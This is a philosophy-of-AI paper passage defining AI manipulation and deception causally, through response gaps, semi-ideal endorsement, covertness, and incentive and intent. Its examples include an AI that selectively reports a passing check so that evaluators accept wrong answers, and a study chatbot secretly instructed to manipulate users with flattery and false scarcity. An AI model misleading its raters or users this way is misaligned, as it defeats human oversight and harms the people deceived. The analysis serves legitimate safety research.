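To detect the difference, we have to let the message vary with the truth. Let A be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, as before, and let S stand for the results of the checks. The graph is now A → S → M → E → V. Let π be the AI's policy for choosing messages, and define the gap as

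G(π) = P(V = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(V = 1 | do(A = 0))

where the AI follows π in both terms. The response condition requires that G(π) be no smaller than G(π₀), where π₀ is a baseline policy.

The gap is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 for the plain report and 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 for the crafted one. A developer who tested the two AIs only on questions they answered correctly would see acceptance rise from 80% to 95% and might consider this an improvement. But if half of all answers are right, an answer that the evaluator accepts is right 73% of the time after a plain report and only 51% of the time after a crafted one, so acceptance after a crafted report is almost no evidence that the answer is right.

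An experimenter cannot change the laws of physics but can assign the AI a right or a wrong answer to defend. This is better than comparing right and wrong answers from ordinary use. If easy questions there attract both right answers and generous raters, raters will accept right answers more often even if none of them reads the messages. In the conversations without feedback that Jones and colleagues studied, where models argued for assigned answers, the gap was 0.33.

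G is an average over evaluators and questions. An individual verdict tracks the truth if the evaluator would accept the answer if it were right and reject it if it were wrong. The two acceptance rates limit how often this happens but don't determine it exactly. The share of verdicts that track the truth is at least the gap and at most the share of wrong answers that evaluators reject. That share is therefore between 50% and 70% for the plain report, and between 5% and 10% for the crafted one.

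The choice of baseline matters a lot. The second AI could have shown the evaluator all eight results. Suppose an evaluator who sees them accepts the answer 19 times in 20 if at least five checks passed, and rejects it if fewer did.

| What the AI reports | Acceptance if right | Acceptance if wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One check, chosen in advance | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
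| One passing check out of eight | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| All eight checks | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 |

The crafted report is a slight improvement on an answer that comes without any checks, but even the plain report fails the test when compared with full disclosure. Breakey's fifth condition suggests using as the baseline the report that the evaluator has reason to think they are getting. If the evaluator assumes that the AI ran one check and reported it, the plain report is the right baseline. A debate judge who knows that each side will present only favourable evidence has different expectations. Breakey makes a similar allowance for jurors, who know that the rules keep some information from them, and for the customers of salespeople.

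Requiring a perfect gap of 1 would avoid the need for a baseline, but it would be unreasonable because evaluators make some mistakes even when they see all eight results. Dowding and Oprea object that many philosophical accounts of manipulation make no allowance for how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. This objection applies less to Noggle's 1996 account, which strictly speaking covers only attempts to make people fall further short of that ideal than they already do.

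A smaller gap doesn't always mean more wrong verdicts. If 90% of the AI's answers are right, evaluators in this example reach the correct verdict in 79% of cases after a plain report and 86.5% after a crafted one, because the plain report leads them to reject many right answers. The crafted report produces more correct verdicts whenever more than 80% of answers are right. But an evaluator who accepted every answer unread would be correct in 90% of cases, more often than with either report. That might satisfy someone who just wants to know the answer, but it would catch none of the AI's mistakes. The gap is therefore the better measure for a developer who employs raters to catch those mistakes.

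### Right verdicts and wrong reasons

Renzo's clause about acting for the wrong reason covers cases that the gap misses. An AI might offer a convincing but invalid derivation when its answer is right, and no derivation when its answer is wrong. If evaluators accept nearly all of the right answers and few of the wrong ones, the gap is close to 1, even though the invalid derivation is what persuades them. To detect this, we would have to vary whether the derivation is valid while keeping the answer fixed, and see whether the verdict changes. A response condition can therefore concern either the truth of the answer or the reasons for believing it, and a message can pass one version and fail the other.

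In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a politician who cares nothing for the environment but notices that voters do, presents them with good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. Klenk considers this manipulation, even though the voters have accepted good arguments for a true conclusion. Klenk uses the case as a counterexample to the trickery account, since the politician isn't trying to make anyone's beliefs or emotions fall short of an ideal.

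A defender of the trickery account might reply that the voters violate a norm against acting on insincere influence. Klenk answers that this is nearly circular, because manipulation would then be an attempt to make people violate a norm against being manipulated. Barnhill's clause about self-interest doesn't help either, because the result may be good for the voters.

The response condition doesn't count the politician's conduct as manipulation, provided the voters would have rejected the arguments if they had been bad. This seems right for a condition about impaired reasoning, because the voters' reasoning isn't impaired. If the politician does manipulate them, it is because of the reasons for choosing those arguments, and a selection condition is needed to cover that.

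Gorin's definition is harder to classify because it requires the influence, rather than the person influenced, to fail to track reasons. In the example with the checks, the second AI can report a pass in almost 100% of cases when its answer is right and in 95% when it is wrong, so its message hardly depends on the truth. The politician's speeches may not depend on the truth either, if the politician would have argued against environmental protection to voters who disliked it. But voters who can recognise a bad argument may still track the truth even when the politician does not.

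### Tarsney's criterion

Tarsney's alternative to the bypassing account depends on what people would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A person is in such conditions with respect to a question or choice if they

- have all the available information that is relevant to it in front of them, and
- have had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. Tarsney doesn't assume that people in these conditions draw the right conclusions, reason well or have unlimited time. He keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could put people in something like them and observe what they conclude.

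A statement is *deceptive* with respect to a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs further from those they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to move their behaviour further from the behaviour they would endorse under those conditions. People endorse a belief or action, in this sense, if under semi-ideal conditions they would regard it as rational or otherwise appropriate in their actual circumstances. What they would endorse can differ from what they would do under semi-ideal conditions. For example, a patient who knows little about an operation may be wise to ask more questions before agreeing to it. A fully informed version of the patient wouldn't need to ask them, but could still endorse the actual patient's asking.

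For beliefs, we can measure the distance with probabilities. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 50% likely and would settle on 60% under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers their estimate to 40% is deceptive. So is one that raises it to 90%, because they end up 30 points away from 60% after starting only 10 points away. An AI can therefore deceive people by overselling a true claim. For choices, Tarsney suggests ranking the options. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make a person choose an option that they would, under semi-ideal conditions, consider worse than the one they would have chosen without the statement.

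An AI can mislead in this sense without saying anything false. A politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes, knowing that everyone will, is misleading by this standard. Tarsney also leaves the speaker's beliefs and intentions out of the definitions, for two reasons. First, it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions, and even if they do, it is difficult to say which ones a particular system has. We can't always use the beliefs and intentions of the humans involved instead, because a political campaign might send misleading AI-written messages without anyone on its staff knowing. The second reason is practical and more important. An AI that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous whatever its mental states, if it has any. Tarsney concedes that mental states could still help to predict behaviour, since a system that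 intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances.

To apply the criterion directly, researchers would have to compare what people believe or choose at the outset, after hearing from the AI, and under conditions as close to semi-ideal as they can manage. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and suggests training other AI systems to do part of it. Owain Evans and colleagues suggest an easier method, in which users ask the AI whether they would change their minds after researching the topic for a day. Tarsney replies that people often can't question an advertisement, and that a capable AI might discourage the question or find a misleading answer that isn't strictly false.

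### Where the two tests disagree

The response condition applies to an AI's policy, whereas Tarsney's definitions apply to its individual statements. Suppose that evaluators who saw all the evidence would endorse accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. When the second AI reports its one passing check in support of a right answer, it moves the evaluator towards the verdict they would endorse, so under Tarsney's definitions the statement isn't manipulative with respect to that choice. The same statement in support of a wrong answer is manipulative. Under the response condition, the policy that produces both statements is objectionable.

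The two tests are more similar if "tends" in Tarsney's definitions covers what the sentence would do across both right and wrong answers. They would still differ, because an evaluator who makes many mistakes in one direction could get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones while ending up closer, on average, to the verdicts they would endorse. Tarsney's test seems more useful for judging a single conversation, but the gap is more informative for deciding whether to trust the AI's next answer.

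The tests also give different results for people who would still be wrong under semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney considers an AI that hides evidence about the side effects of vaccines to promote the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Suppose a user is 50% confident that a vaccine is safe, and would fall to 40% after reading everything available, because some of it is frightening. The AI leaves out the frightening parts, and the user's confidence rises to 90%. If the vaccine is safe and the AI would have been less reassuring about a dangerous one, its policy may widen the gap between how readily the user accepts safe vaccines and how readily they accept dangerous ones. If it does, the policy passes the response condition, but what the AI said is still deceptive under Tarsney's test.

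Tarsney intends this result. If an AI were allowed to mislead people for their own good, someone would have to decide which beliefs are justified and what is good for people. Tarsney expects that in practice developers or regulators would impose their own views. But honest help can also fail the test. If the AI persuaded the same user with a sound and complete summary of the safety trials, it would still have moved them away from the 40% they would endorse.

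### Which reasons, and whose ideals?

The encyclopedia raises a difficulty for all definitions based on responding to reasons. There are many kinds of reason. They can be moral or prudential, for example, and can depend on the facts or on what a person knows. The rater who accepted an answer to avoid an unpleasant argument was responding to a prudential reason, though not to any evidence about the answer.

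Even if we consider only evidence, the verdict could be responding to at least three things: whether the answer is right (A), the results of all the checks (S), or what the AI reported (M). The evaluator who accepts the crafted report responds sensibly to M, so by that standard their reasoning is unimpaired, and it would be difficult to identify a mistake under the Mistake Account. Judged by S, they have usually gone wrong when the answer is wrong. A and S can also conflict. If a right answer happens to fail seven checks out of eight, an AI that reports only the one pass leads the evaluator to the truth even though most of the evidence points the other way. For a rater whose job is to say whether answers are correct, truth seems the natural standard over many verdicts, but it would be harsh to call a single verdict faulty because the evidence happened to be misleading.

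Another question is who decides what counts as a fault. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle considers objective ideals, the target's own view and the influencer's view, and chooses the influencer's. A person who says something false isn't lying if they believe it, and Noggle thinks manipulation should work the same way. He also argues that a rule against manipulation makes little sense if people can't tell when they are breaking it, and they can be sure only of what they themselves consider ideal.

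This account has some uncomfortable consequences. It implies that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears doesn't manipulate anyone, because he considers those fears appropriate. Noggle still condemns him on other grounds and says that he might be worse than a manipulator. A sincere advertiser doesn't manipulate anyone either, and it seems that Anna doesn't, since she leaves out only what she expects to mislead Bob. Breakey objects that Bob should get to judge that for himself. Hanna prefers an objective standard, and Barnhill suggests that our ordinary use of the word "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point.

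The influencer's view is an especially awkward standard for AI because it requires the AI to have something that plays the role of a belief about the answer. The crafted report affects evaluators in the same way whether or not the AI has one. Tarsney makes a similar objection to a causal definition of deception that Ward and colleagues proposed in 2023. That definition requires the AI to have an intention and a belief, and a third party to judge that the evaluator's resulting belief is false.

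Objective standards carry a different risk, which is prejudice about whose choices are rational. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller's book *Phishing for Phools* describes various sales practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire objects that the book is too quick to treat the choices of people poorer than Akerlof and Shiller as irrational, and therefore as products of manipulation. A modeller who codes such choices as mistakes would build the same prejudice into the equations.

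### What a causal model can supply

For a physics question with a known answer, a causal model can include nearly everything in the response condition. An experimenter can set A and measure the gap as the difference between two rates. Someone still has to mark the answers and decide that verdicts ought to follow the truth, but few people would object to either. The response condition is much harder to model for emotions. Noggle doubts that there is any objective standard for which emotion is appropriate, and points out that we have no procedure for deciding which facts are relevant to a situation.

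Tarsney's standard depends less on such judgements, because what a person would endorse is itself a causal quantity. Let W be the verdict the evaluator would endorse under do(I = all available relevant information, T = enough time). We can then compare W with the evaluator's verdicts under the actual message and under the baseline. W need not be true or wise, and only the evaluator has to endorse it.

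However, W may not have a single value. People who reason imperfectly could endorse different verdicts depending on the order in which they read the evidence, just as patients react differently to survival and mortality figures. Somebody has to choose that order and decide what is relevant enough to include. A file prepared by an AI could be as selective as the crafted report.

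## Covertness: influence that works because the evaluator is unaware of it

The crafted report works only while the evaluator doesn't know how the AI produced it. If she knew that the AI had run eight checks and would report any one that passed, she would realise that wrong answers also nearly always pass at least one check, so the report should hardly affect her verdict. Covertness accounts hold that an influence is manipulative because it depends on the target's ignorance in this way.

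### Hidden influence and hidden intent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early version by the political theorist Alan Ware, who in 1981 characterised manipulation as influence whose workings the target doesn't know or doesn't understand. Alan Strudler's 2005 version is more explicitly causal. He holds that someone manipulates a person if they set off a causal chain to change what the person does, and this works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Strudler offers this as a sufficient condition, so there may be other kinds of manipulation.

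*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most influential version, defining manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. "Covertly" means that the person isn't conscious of the influence and couldn't easily become so. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are both open. Someone coerced into handing a wallet to a robber, for example, knows why they did it. A person who knows about an influence can take it into account like any other consideration. People who discover they were manipulated feel played, because they didn't understand their own motives at the time.

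On this account, Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because the labels openly help people think about what they eat. They find it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthier food at eye level, since this uses a bias that customers are unlikely to notice, but they add that it might still be justified.

Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield hold that manipulators hide their intentions. According to Belohrad, manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Whitfield requires methods that "obscure and render deniable" the manipulator's aims. These accounts cover people who can see that someone is influencing them but are wrong about the purpose, such as a patient who doesn't know that a drug company pays the doctor. W. Jared Parmer takes a similar view of gamification, which turns activities such as learning a language into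 games. According to the summary in Jongepier and Klenk's (2022) *Introduction and overview of chapters*, gamification becomes manipulative when its designers deceive people about their purposes.

### Four things an evaluator might not know

For an AI's message, "unaware" could refer to at least four different facts:

- **Presence:** an AI wrote the message.
- **Tactic:** the message uses some method, such as a confident tone, that tends to raise acceptance.
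- **Aim:** the AI gains something if the evaluator accepts.
- **Training:** the AI writes this way because of how its developer trained it.

An evaluator can know some of these and not others. A paid rater knows that an AI wrote the physics answer, and may know that the AI is rewarded when the answer is accepted, but might never notice the effect of the answer's tone. The tactic matters most for Ware and Strudler, and the aim for Belohrad and Whitfield.

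Training is the most awkward of the four. If training on raters' approval has produced an authoritative tone that nobody asked for, the developer might be as unaware of the tactic as the rater, in which case nobody could disclose it. It would count as hidden for Susser and colleagues because the rater couldn't easily discover it, but it would be difficult to say who intended it.

It is also unclear how much the evaluator has to know for an influence not to count as covert. Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Defenders of covertness reply that smokers understand well enough why the pictures are there. This seems right for cigarette packets, but a rater might know that confident people are persuasive in general without realising that confidence is persuading her now. A test of covertness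 therefore has to specify what the evaluator learns.

### Comparing the effect with and without awareness

Let N be 1 if the evaluator knows the relevant fact, for instance that the message uses a certain tactic, and 0 otherwise. As before, m is the actual message and m₀ the baseline. The rise in acceptance at each level of awareness is

Δ(n) = P(V = 1 | do(M = m, N = n)) − P(V = 1 | do(M = m₀, N = n))

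Strudler's condition is a response condition. Read strictly, it holds if Δ(0) is positive and Δ(1) is zero. Awareness would completely eliminate few real influences, so a practical version might require only that it remove most of the rise.

The test sets N by intervention, choosing half the evaluators at random and telling them about the tactic. People who spot a tactic by themselves are probably more suspicious than average and might have rejected the answer anyway, so comparing them with people who noticed nothing would exaggerate the effect of awareness.

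Awareness need not lie on the path from message to verdict. Suppose that a tone works entirely through felt authority, M → C → V, and that the probability of acceptance is

P(V = 1) = 0.2 + 0.40C − 0.35CN

The tone raises acceptance by 0.40 if the evaluator is unaware of the tactic and by 0.05 if she is aware of it. The influence travels along the same path in both cases, but N, which has its own arrow into V, also changes how much C affects V. A list of permitted paths therefore can't express the requirement that an influence still work when the evaluator is aware of it.

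The message can also affect awareness. An AI that announces its tactic, or distracts the evaluator from it, adds a path M → N → V. The test removes the arrow from M to N, so it measures whether the influence depends on the evaluator's ignorance, no matter who caused it.

### Three invented cases

In the *hidden tactic* case, the AI imitates the evaluator's vocabulary and punctuation, because people tend to trust writing that resembles theirs. In the *guilt appeal*, the AI tells her that a rejection will ruin months of work by the team that built it. In the *honest report*, the AI describes a check that it chose in advance and gives the result, but the evaluator distrusts AI authors and doesn't know that an AI wrote the report. Being aware means knowing about the imitation in the first case, recognising the appeal to guilt in the second, and knowing who wrote the report in the third.

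| Message | Rise if unaware | Rise if aware | Share of the rise that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tactic | 0.40 | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| Guilt appeal | 0.40 | 0.35 | 87.5% |
| Honest report | 0.40 | 0.10 | 25% |

If we call a message manipulative when awareness removes at least half of its effect, the hidden tactic counts as manipulative, which seems correct. If the message never discourages anyone from accepting, the imitation would cause between 35% and 40% of evaluators to accept if they were unaware of it but not if they were aware of it. Strudler's "only because" is literally true of these evaluators.

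The guilt appeal doesn't count as covert influence, although it is the sort of thing people mean when they complain of manipulation. The evaluator can recognise exactly what the AI is doing and still feel too guilty to reject the answer. Lowering the threshold until the guilt appeal counted would be useless, because almost any message loses a little force when people look at it more closely and would then count too.

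The covertness criterion wrongly counts the honest report as manipulative. Suppose that the reader accepts an unsupported answer 20% of the time and an answer with the report 60% of the time. When she learns that an AI wrote both, these rates fall to 10% and 20%, although the report is just as accurate. If AI authors are as reliable as human ones, she is prejudiced against them, and telling her that an AI was the author makes her verdicts worse. Klenk (2021) makes a related point in *(Online) manipulation*, that we often fail to notice influences nobody is hiding, such as what a nurse does during an operation, and that this doesn't make them manipulative.

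Counting only awareness of tactics would exclude the honest report, provided that describing a check doesn't count as a tactic. But describing a check is also a method of raising acceptance, so we would first need a view about which methods are suspect. We also can't tell from the numbers whether the reader's distrust is a prejudice. If AI authors were in fact much less reliable, the same fall from 0.40 to 0.10 would mean that she had been giving the report too much credit. To distinguish these two cases, we need an outside standard, or at least some information about the authors' records.

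### An experiment with disclosures

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment that comes close to the disclosure test. The researchers recruited 500 adults in the United States and analysed results from 488. Participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how confident they were. They then chose one of the topics they had rated low and discussed it with a chatbot, sending seven to ten messages.

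The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had secret instructions to steer people towards something harmful, such as risky decisions when they asked about managing money. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. Before each reply it planned at most one tactic and one hidden incentive, and it backed off when the participant resisted.

The researchers randomly assigned 250 people to an ordinary chat window and 238 to one with disclosures. After the chatbot's third reply, the disclosure group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with labels under the replies that contained a tactic. Participants could open a reply to see the suspect phrase, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be affecting them and the hidden incentive it might serve.

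Beliefs moved an average of 15.30 points towards the chatbot's objective in the ordinary window and 3.30 points with disclosures. The 12-point difference is half a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.9 to 16.3 after adjustment for topic. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the disclosures didn't just leave people unsure what to think.

This is good evidence that much of the chatbot's influence depended on people not having the information in the disclosures. That influence resembles the hidden tactic more than the guilt appeal. But the chatbot mixed tactics, and the average effect could hide a few that work just as well when disclosed.

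The researchers report 78% less belief shift, but this figure is less secure than the 12-point difference. It compares ratings before and after the conversation, whereas Δ compares the actual message with a baseline, and nobody in the experiment talked to a neutral chatbot. Since participants discussed topics they had rated low, their second ratings might have risen a little anyway. If a neutral conversation would have raised ratings by 3 points in each group, the disclosures removed about 98% of the chatbot's effect. If it would have lowered them by 3 points, the disclosures removed about 66%. The difference between the groups is 12 points in either case.

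The two groups also don't cleanly separate aware people from unaware people. The disclosure group had already read three replies before the notice appeared, and some may have ignored the labels afterwards. Some people in the ordinary window may have seen through the chatbot on their own. In an earlier trial with 12 participants, its manipulation was often so obvious that the researchers made it subtler for the main study. If disclosures work only by making people aware, this suggests that awareness has a larger effect than 12 points.

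A more serious gap is that every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. Without an honest one for comparison, we can't tell how much the disclosures exposed particular tactics and how much they made people distrust whatever the chatbot wrote, as in the case of the honest report. Some results suggest general distrust. On scales from 1 to 7, the disclosure group rated the chatbot lower than the other group did on both good intentions (3.51 against 5.02) and capability (4.09 against 5.09). After the researchers had told everyone the chatbot's aim, belief that AI assistants in general have their users' interests at heart had fallen from 4.61 to 4.18 in the disclosure group, but only from 4.60 to 4.54 in the other.

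The disclosures also revealed tactics and incentives together, so the experiment can't show which kind of ignorance mattered. A follow-up could tell some people only about the tactics and others only about the incentives. It could also add an honest chatbot with equally prominent labels, such as "cites a statistic". If the honest chatbot kept most of its influence and the manipulative one did not, that would support Strudler's condition much more directly.

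Such labels would be hard to produce outside the laboratory. The researchers took theirs from the chatbot's own plans, but an AI that had picked up a tactic in training might have no plan to read. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs.

### Manipulation in the open

Klenk argues that manipulation is often not hidden. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father Mike, who thinks the city is too dangerous, keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. In another example, from Moti Gorin, two employees are competing for a promotion, and one openly tempts the other, a recovering alcoholic, to drink. Klenk adds the example of Zaire, an online marketer who sees more and more advertisements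 for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how and why they reach her, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Another of Klenk's cases is less convincing. Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. Those soldiers knew the promise was false, but the propagandists hoped that white soldiers wouldn't realize they knew. The resulting distrust led the army to withdraw the African American units. Klenk considers this overt because the Americans were aware of the scheme. But it seems to have depended on white soldiers not realizing that the African American soldiers knew the promise was false, and telling them so might well have defeated it.

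Klenk also objects that the covertness account implies a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride hasn't manipulated the customer if the customer notices. Klenk thinks this makes manipulation depend on the wrong person, since the salesman has done the same thing whether or not the customer notices. The account also suggests that victims who could have noticed are partly at fault, and it encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

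Susser and colleagues suspect that most overt guilt trips and temptations are failed attempts at covert ones. They call attempted covertness central to manipulation, but say that a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware. On this view, the salesman tried to manipulate the customer and failed. Klenk reads them as rejecting a definition of manipulation in terms of attempts, and thinks such a definition would weaken their case that the growth of hidden influence online is a growth in manipulation.

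The distinction between attempt and success seems reasonable. Whether a lie deceives anyone also depends on the listener, and we don't usually blame people for believing lies. Klenk's worry about policy is more convincing. An interface that labels manipulation leaves users to defend themselves, and DISARM's developers say that resisting manipulation shouldn't be the user's responsibility alone.

But appealing to failed attempts doesn't help with Mike, who isn't trying to hide anything. Appealing to hidden intent doesn't help either, because, as the encyclopedia points out, a teenager who nags for a new phone obviously wants one. Whitfield might reply that the intention need only be deniable, but nagging seems to work just as well when nobody could deny its purpose.

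Defenders of covertness can also deny that these cases are manipulation. If Janice can't resist the guilt, they argue, Mike has coerced her, and if she can, she has merely acted on a bad reason. This reply is attractive because it keeps manipulation separate from coercion. Klenk admits that the boundary is hard to draw without covertness, since someone who knowingly goes along with an influence may seem either to be acting willingly or to be coerced. Carroll and colleagues also argue that covertness is a prerequisite for manipulation.

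The reply draws a clear boundary but reclassifies some familiar examples. Nothing prevents Janice from going to New York, so "coercion" is too strong, and treating a guilt trip as a weak argument ignores how it works. Knowing about an influence doesn't always give people the power to stop it. Marianna Capasso makes a similar point about digital nudges. Jongepier and Klenk report that her main worry, beyond their lack of transparency, is that they place people under someone else's control without democratic means of contesting it. These examples don't refute Strudler's more modest claim, because a sufficient condition need not cover every case of manipulation, though the honest report is still a problem for it.

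Attempted covertness also suggests a different experiment, in which we vary what the AI expects the evaluator to know. We could tell it that labels will expose its tactics to some evaluators and not to others, and see whether its messages change. An AI that flatters only the evaluators who won't see a label is attempting covert influence in this sense, even if the flattery has no effect, so attempted covertness would be a selection condition.

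## Incentive and intent: why the AI chose the message

Two AIs can send an evaluator the same flattering sentence for different reasons. One might have learned to flatter from polite conversations in its training data, while the other chose the sentence because flattered evaluators accept more answers. Selection conditions concern why the AI chose the message, so they require a causal model that includes the AI's decision and its reward.

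### What the AI stands to gain

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive with a thought experiment. Suppose the AI could choose how its message affects one variable, X, separately from the message's other effects. If that choice would affect the AI's reward, the AI has an instrumental control incentive on X.

To state this exactly, let R be the AI's reward, m* the message that an optimal policy sends given what the AI observes, and m′ some other message. Let X take the value it would have had under m′, while everything else responds to m*. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some m′ gives

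E[R(m*, X(m′))] ≠ E[R(m*)]

The difference between the two sides is one of Pearl's indirect effects, with the optimal message as the baseline.

In the physics example, the optimal message presents evidence in a confident tone, and the evaluator accepts it with probability 0.9. If felt authority (C) were at the level a neutral tone would produce, that probability would fall to 0.5, so the AI has an incentive to influence felt authority. If the evaluator's understanding of the evidence (E) were at the level a message without evidence would produce, the probability would fall to 0.4, so the AI also has an incentive to help the evaluator understand. Instrumental control incentives therefore cover both honest and questionable influence.

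Often we know only the graph, not the equations. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the AI's decision through X to its reward. We can therefore rule the incentive out if there is no such path, but finding one shows only that some set of equations would create the incentive. For example, if evaluators ignored tone completely, the AI would gain nothing by sounding confident, even though the graph has an arrow from C to V. The graph also can't show which of two incentives is stronger.

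An AI has an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. An AI would benefit if its evaluators had studied more physics, but it can't change their education, so it has no such incentive over it. A confident tone might make some evaluators permanently lose interest in physics. If the reward doesn't depend on this, the AI has no incentive to cause it, even if every optimal policy causes it.

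### Incentives that an AI doesn't act on

An AI can have an incentive without acting on it. Suppose the AI in the physics example always sends evidence in a neutral tone, which leaves felt authority at its baseline. It earns 0.5 on average when it could earn 0.9. It still has an incentive to influence felt authority, because the incentive depends on what an optimal policy would gain.

Carroll and colleagues list several reasons why an AI with an incentive to manipulate might not do so, including too little data or training, a model that isn't capable enough, and training that settles on a good but not optimal policy. They also note that manipulation doesn't require an incentive. A randomly initialised AI could in principle manipulate someone by chance, although this is extremely unlikely, and a language model can reproduce manipulative passages from its training data whether or not it has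 an incentive to.

Carroll and colleagues therefore treat intent as separate from incentive. Suppose an AI in training tries out messages at random and happens to send one that is covert, harmful and well rewarded. It had an incentive to send that message, but it seems to have sent it by accident. In their view, an AI has intent only if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They admit that nobody agrees on how to measure this. The most developed proposals consider what would have made another action just as attractive to the AI, rather than looking for a plan inside it.

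### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner on intent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that people intend an outcome if they wouldn't have acted without it. They show why this is too simple with the story of Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis values Rufus's death at 50, Sibella's death at 50 and going to jail at −200. Suppose the chance of jail is 10%. Planting the bomb is then worth 50 + 50 − 20 = 80 to him. Louis would still plant the bomb if it could kill only one of them, whichever one that was, so the simple idea implies that he intends neither death.

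Under their definition, we instead suppose that some of the outcomes will happen whatever the agent does, and check whether another action becomes at least as good. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 50 to Louis, less than the 80 from planting the bomb. If Rufus and Sibella were both going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100. The two deaths together are the smallest set of outcomes that removes his reason to plant the bomb, so he intends to affect both. If he cared only about Rufus, Rufus's death alone would be enough, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

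Under this definition, what someone intends depends on which other actions we compare with the one he chose. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, someone can save George, save Tom and Jim but lose a pair of nice new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10, the shoes at 10.5 and the trouble of a rescue at −1. Saving George is worth 9 to him and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so he saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. Compared with saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to protect his shoes, because if they were safe either way, saving two people would be worth 19 and he would do that instead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the comparison may need to include whatever society regards as the moral choice, so what a person counts as intending could depend partly on a standard that isn't his own.

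The same thing happens with the physics answer. The AI sends evidence in a confident tone and earns 0.9. The table gives the expected reward of three other messages if we fix E, C or both at the values the AI's actual message produces.

| Message used for comparison | E fixed | C fixed | Both fixed | What the AI intends to affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Understanding and felt authority |
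| Evidence, neutral tone | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Felt authority |
| Confident tone, no evidence | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Understanding |

In every row, the AI intends to get its answer accepted, but its other intentions change with the comparison. Someone who complains about the tone presumably has the second row in mind, since they wouldn't have objected to the same evidence in a neutral tone. Someone defending the AI could cite the third row and say that the AI only wanted to help the evaluator understand. Both would be applying the definition correctly.

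### The correction by Ward and colleagues

So far the definition covers which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values it wants them to have. Suppose a doctor performs a risky operation on a patient with lung cancer, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who discuss this example, therefore add that an agent intends to bring about a particular outcome only if it is the best for the agent among those that could have resulted.

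This works for the doctor but causes problems in other cases. Ward and colleagues imagine a video recommender whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app still running. The recommender earns the most when this happens, but it can't make the user fall asleep. Because sleep is the best possible outcome, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule implies that the recommender intends the user to "watch" while asleep and doesn't intend the ordinary watching that its choices bring about.

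Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another policy would make the other policy just as good. Let π be the AI's policy and π̂ an alternative. Let Y be a set of variables and W the settings in which we fix them, where a setting specifies everything that the model leaves to chance. The main condition is

E[R under π] ≤ E[R under π̂, with Y held in W at its values under π]

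The inequality must also fail for any smaller choice of Y or W. This requirement excludes side effects. It also excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway, because fixing them adds nothing to the reward.

We can apply this to individual evaluators in the physics example by comparing the AI's message with the same evidence in a neutral tone. Evaluators with U below 0.5 would accept either message, and those above 0.9 would reject both. The inequality holds once we guarantee acceptance by the 40% in between, so theirs are the only acceptances the AI intends relative to this alternative.

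Under this definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world, so the recommender can't intend the user to fall asleep. Intent also has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive. An agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision through that outcome to its reward, and for any graph with such a path, some equations and some policy produce the intention. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that their definition captures instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to something else, as when a robot intends to get hold of coffee beans so that it can fetch coffee.

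An incentive depends on what optimal policies could gain, while intent depends on why the AI follows its actual policy. The AI that always uses a neutral tone has an incentive to influence felt authority but doesn't intend to, because its decision doesn't change felt authority.

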